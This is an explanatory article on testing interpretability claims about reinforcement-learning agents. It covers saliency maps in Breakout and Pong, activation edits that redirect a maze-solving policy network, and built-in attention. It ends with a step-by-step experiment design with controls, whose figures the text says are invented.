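Researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods, while QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates a range of possible returns instead of only their average. In Breakout, saliency in all four groups first moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores rose much. The bricks' share of saliency later returned to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN agents still reached about the same final score as A2C and PPO agents, so the difference in saliency was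 not visible in performance.

If DQN and QR-DQN agents depend more on the bricks, changing the bricks should harm them more. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured

Δr = (changed reward − normal reward) / normal reward.

An agent that normally scores 400 but scores 20 with recoloured bricks has a Δr of −0.95. During training, DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1, which is almost complete failure, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any group, so the DQN and QR-DQN agents didn't fail with every colour change.

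In the colour test, recolouring the bricks ruined the agents' play, so the bricks must have affected the agents' choices. The totals were not enough to establish this. The number of bricks left affects how well the game is going, so the bricks could have a large share of a Q-value without influencing the choice of action.

Comparing four algorithms leaves many possible reasons for the difference. DQN and QR-DQN both train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share was about 60% with large buffers and as low as about 25% with small ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. This strengthens the link between share and fragility, because both changed together within one algorithm. The pattern was less clear for QR-DQN, and each buffer size had only three agents.

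Their experiment with two balls in a custom version of Pong links saliency totals to the agents' choices. All agents earned points by getting the ordinary ball past the opponent. Some played with an additional ball that had no effect on the reward. For others, hitting the additional ball earned a point and missing it lost one. The additional ball had the larger share of saliency in agents that could earn points with it, and the ordinary ball had the larger share in the others. In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one ball, the 20 agents tested from each version mostly went for the ball with the larger share.

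Much of this result would be predictable without a map, because anyone who knew the rewards could guess which ball an agent would prefer. The more informative finding is that the worthless ball kept a noticeable share of saliency and the agents sometimes pursued it, which one would not expect from the rewards alone.

The paper also states that swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. The appendix reports that new agents trained with the colours swapped showed the same pattern of saliency, but it does not report which ball they chose. The swap also changed the agents' input only slightly, because they received greyscale frames. By the usual conversion formula, the white and yellow balls become similar greys, about 236 and 226 out of 255.

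Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with gradient maps, SmoothGrad and blur maps. All three showed the bricks' prominence in DQN and QR-DQN agents and the preference for one ball or the other. The exact shares of saliency were less consistent. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. In custom Pong, all three alternatives placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, which the main analysis leaves out. The ranking of the algorithms is therefore more reliable than the 60% figure for the bricks, which depends on the saliency method and the list of objects.

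Replication was less successful in a more realistic task, in which a simulated arm presses one of four buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009), which suggests the fixed-button agents had relied on memorised arm positions. A gradient map showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

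The method also requires someone to list the objects in advance, which limits the strategies it can reveal. For Breakout, the list contains the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. A tunnel, being a gap between bricks, has no label, so these totals cannot test the claim about aiming at tunnels. Distances and speeds also have no labels, although a Pong agent may depend more on the distance between ball and paddle than on either object. The analysis also excludes frames in which objects overlap or are missing, and these frames may include some of the most important moments of a game.

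An object's size can also affect its share. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball's share was much larger even before training. So if the wall of bricks has a larger share than the tiny ball, that is only weak evidence that the bricks matter more to an agent. Comparing the bricks' share between two agents on the same images is safer, because the bricks are the same size for both.

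### Editing a maze-solving network

The colour test shows that an agent depends on the bricks, but not how the network uses them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) addressed that question by examining the network's internals. The agent it studied came from the maze experiments of Koch, Langosco and colleagues, and was trained with the cheese always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

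Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in the agent's behaviour without using saliency or attribution maps. They collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close on the screen, even if walls made the route long.

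They then inspected a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16. In 11 of the channels, the strong activations moved with the cheese. These channels resemble the labelled detectors in the CoinRun agent, and the labels needed a similar check.

To test the 11 channels, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels mainly represent the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make little difference, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. The 11% is a control that measures the disturbance from mixing two mazes, and it shows that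 the channels also carry some other information.

Their most striking experiment changed a single number. They set one activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations in the layer, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path to the target:

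(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the per-step probability of following the path to the target, averaged over all possible targets, was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Over ten steps, this difference roughly doubles the probability of following the whole path, from about 0.013 (0.647¹⁰) to about 0.026 (0.695¹⁰).

Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have ways of tracking cheese outside the 11 channels, much as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

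The edits in these experiments show that particular activations represent a position and that the agent tends to go to that position, even when there is no cheese there. They also support a prediction about new situations, which people usually want from an account of a strategy. A map over the pixels cannot establish this much. Bright cheese in such a map would show that the cheese affects the output, but the agent might still be heading for the corner.

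The method has considerable drawbacks. It requires full access to the network, and someone has to find the channels, which Mini and colleagues did by looking through them. They also tuned the size of the edit by hand on one maze. An activation of +5.5 at a place without cheese may be as unlike the later layers' inputs during training as a half-blurred ball is unlike the whole network's. Most of the work concerns one network with 3.5 million parameters, in mazes that contain little besides walls, a mouse and cheese.

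Some results also remain unexplained. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector during play made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Experimenters can therefore control an agent's behaviour with an edit before they understand why it works.

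### Built-in attention and human gaze

Some agents have an attention mechanism, a part of the network that computes a weight for each position in the frame and scales the information from that position by its weight. The weights are part of the network's computation and form a map without a separate saliency method, but the map does not show what later layers do with the information. A position may have a weight of 0.9 even though the value being weighted is close to zero or has no effect on the later layers' output.

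Claims about agents with built-in attention need testing as much as other claims do. Nine of the 46 claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues concerned such agents, and none came with an experiment. In one, Mott and colleagues described "trip-wires" on both sides of the player's ship in Space Invaders that made the agent dodge when a bullet crossed them. This would be easy to test by placing bullets just inside and just outside the supposed wires.

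Maps can also be compared with human gaze. According to Beylier and colleagues, a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues found that blur-type maps of PPO agents became more similar to human gaze during training, and that greater similarity was associated with better performance. This suggests that skilled agents and people often depend on the same parts of the screen, though it does not show that they use those parts in the same way. A useful map may also differ from human gaze. For example, a map that marked the hint pixels in Breakout would be correct even though it would be a poor match for a human player's gaze.

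### From a bright region to a tested claim

The score display in Amidar is a good case for a complete test because existing experiments show that the score matters but not how. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Record which output the map explains.** A score can easily affect the value estimate without affecting the agent's choices, so the display has to be bright in a map of the policy.
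2. **Write the claim in the template.** {Score} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {which part of its route goes with which score} resulting in {taking the turn that usually goes with the displayed score}.
3. **Write down a rival explanation for the same map.** The wrong digits may simply disturb the network, so that it makes more mistakes of every kind.
4. **Find a change that separates the two.** At a junction with three exits, suppose the agent normally goes left. Replace the displayed score with one from another moment in its own play, when it went up. If the claim is true, the agent should now go up more often. If the digits only disturb it, its mistakes should be divided about equally between up and right. The borrowed score is a familiar number, and it has to appear in all four frames of the stack.
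5. **Add matched controls.** Borrow a score from a different moment when the agent also went left, which should rarely change its choice if the claim is true. Then alter a display of similar size elsewhere on the screen, such as the remaining lives.
6. **Fix the number of junctions and the comparison in advance.** Otherwise it is tempting to continue until the result looks right.

With 200 junctions, the two explanations might predict results like these:

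| Score displayed | Explanation | Usual turn | Turn that goes with the borrowed score | Remaining exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from a different turn | Route by score | 120 | 70 | 10 |
| Borrowed from a different turn | Disturbance | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Borrowed from the same turn | Route by score | 190 | (same as usual turn) | 10 in total for the other two exits |

Both explanations predict 80 changed choices in the first two rows, so counting changes would not distinguish them. We need to look at where the agent goes instead. For the same reason, Atrey and colleagues could not settle the question from a fall in total reward.

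An agent's choices at single junctions are not enough to establish a strategy, so the experimenter should also let the agent keep playing with a borrowed score that rises as normal. If the agent uses the score as a guide, it should make several of the turns it usually makes at those scores, as far as the walls allow. Repeating the test with separately trained agents would show whether the result is specific to one set of weights.

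A clear result would support the claim that, at the kinds of junction tested, these agents choose turns partly based on the displayed score. If the mistakes were divided evenly, the experimenter would have to drop the claim about the route and claim only that changing the score affects the policy.
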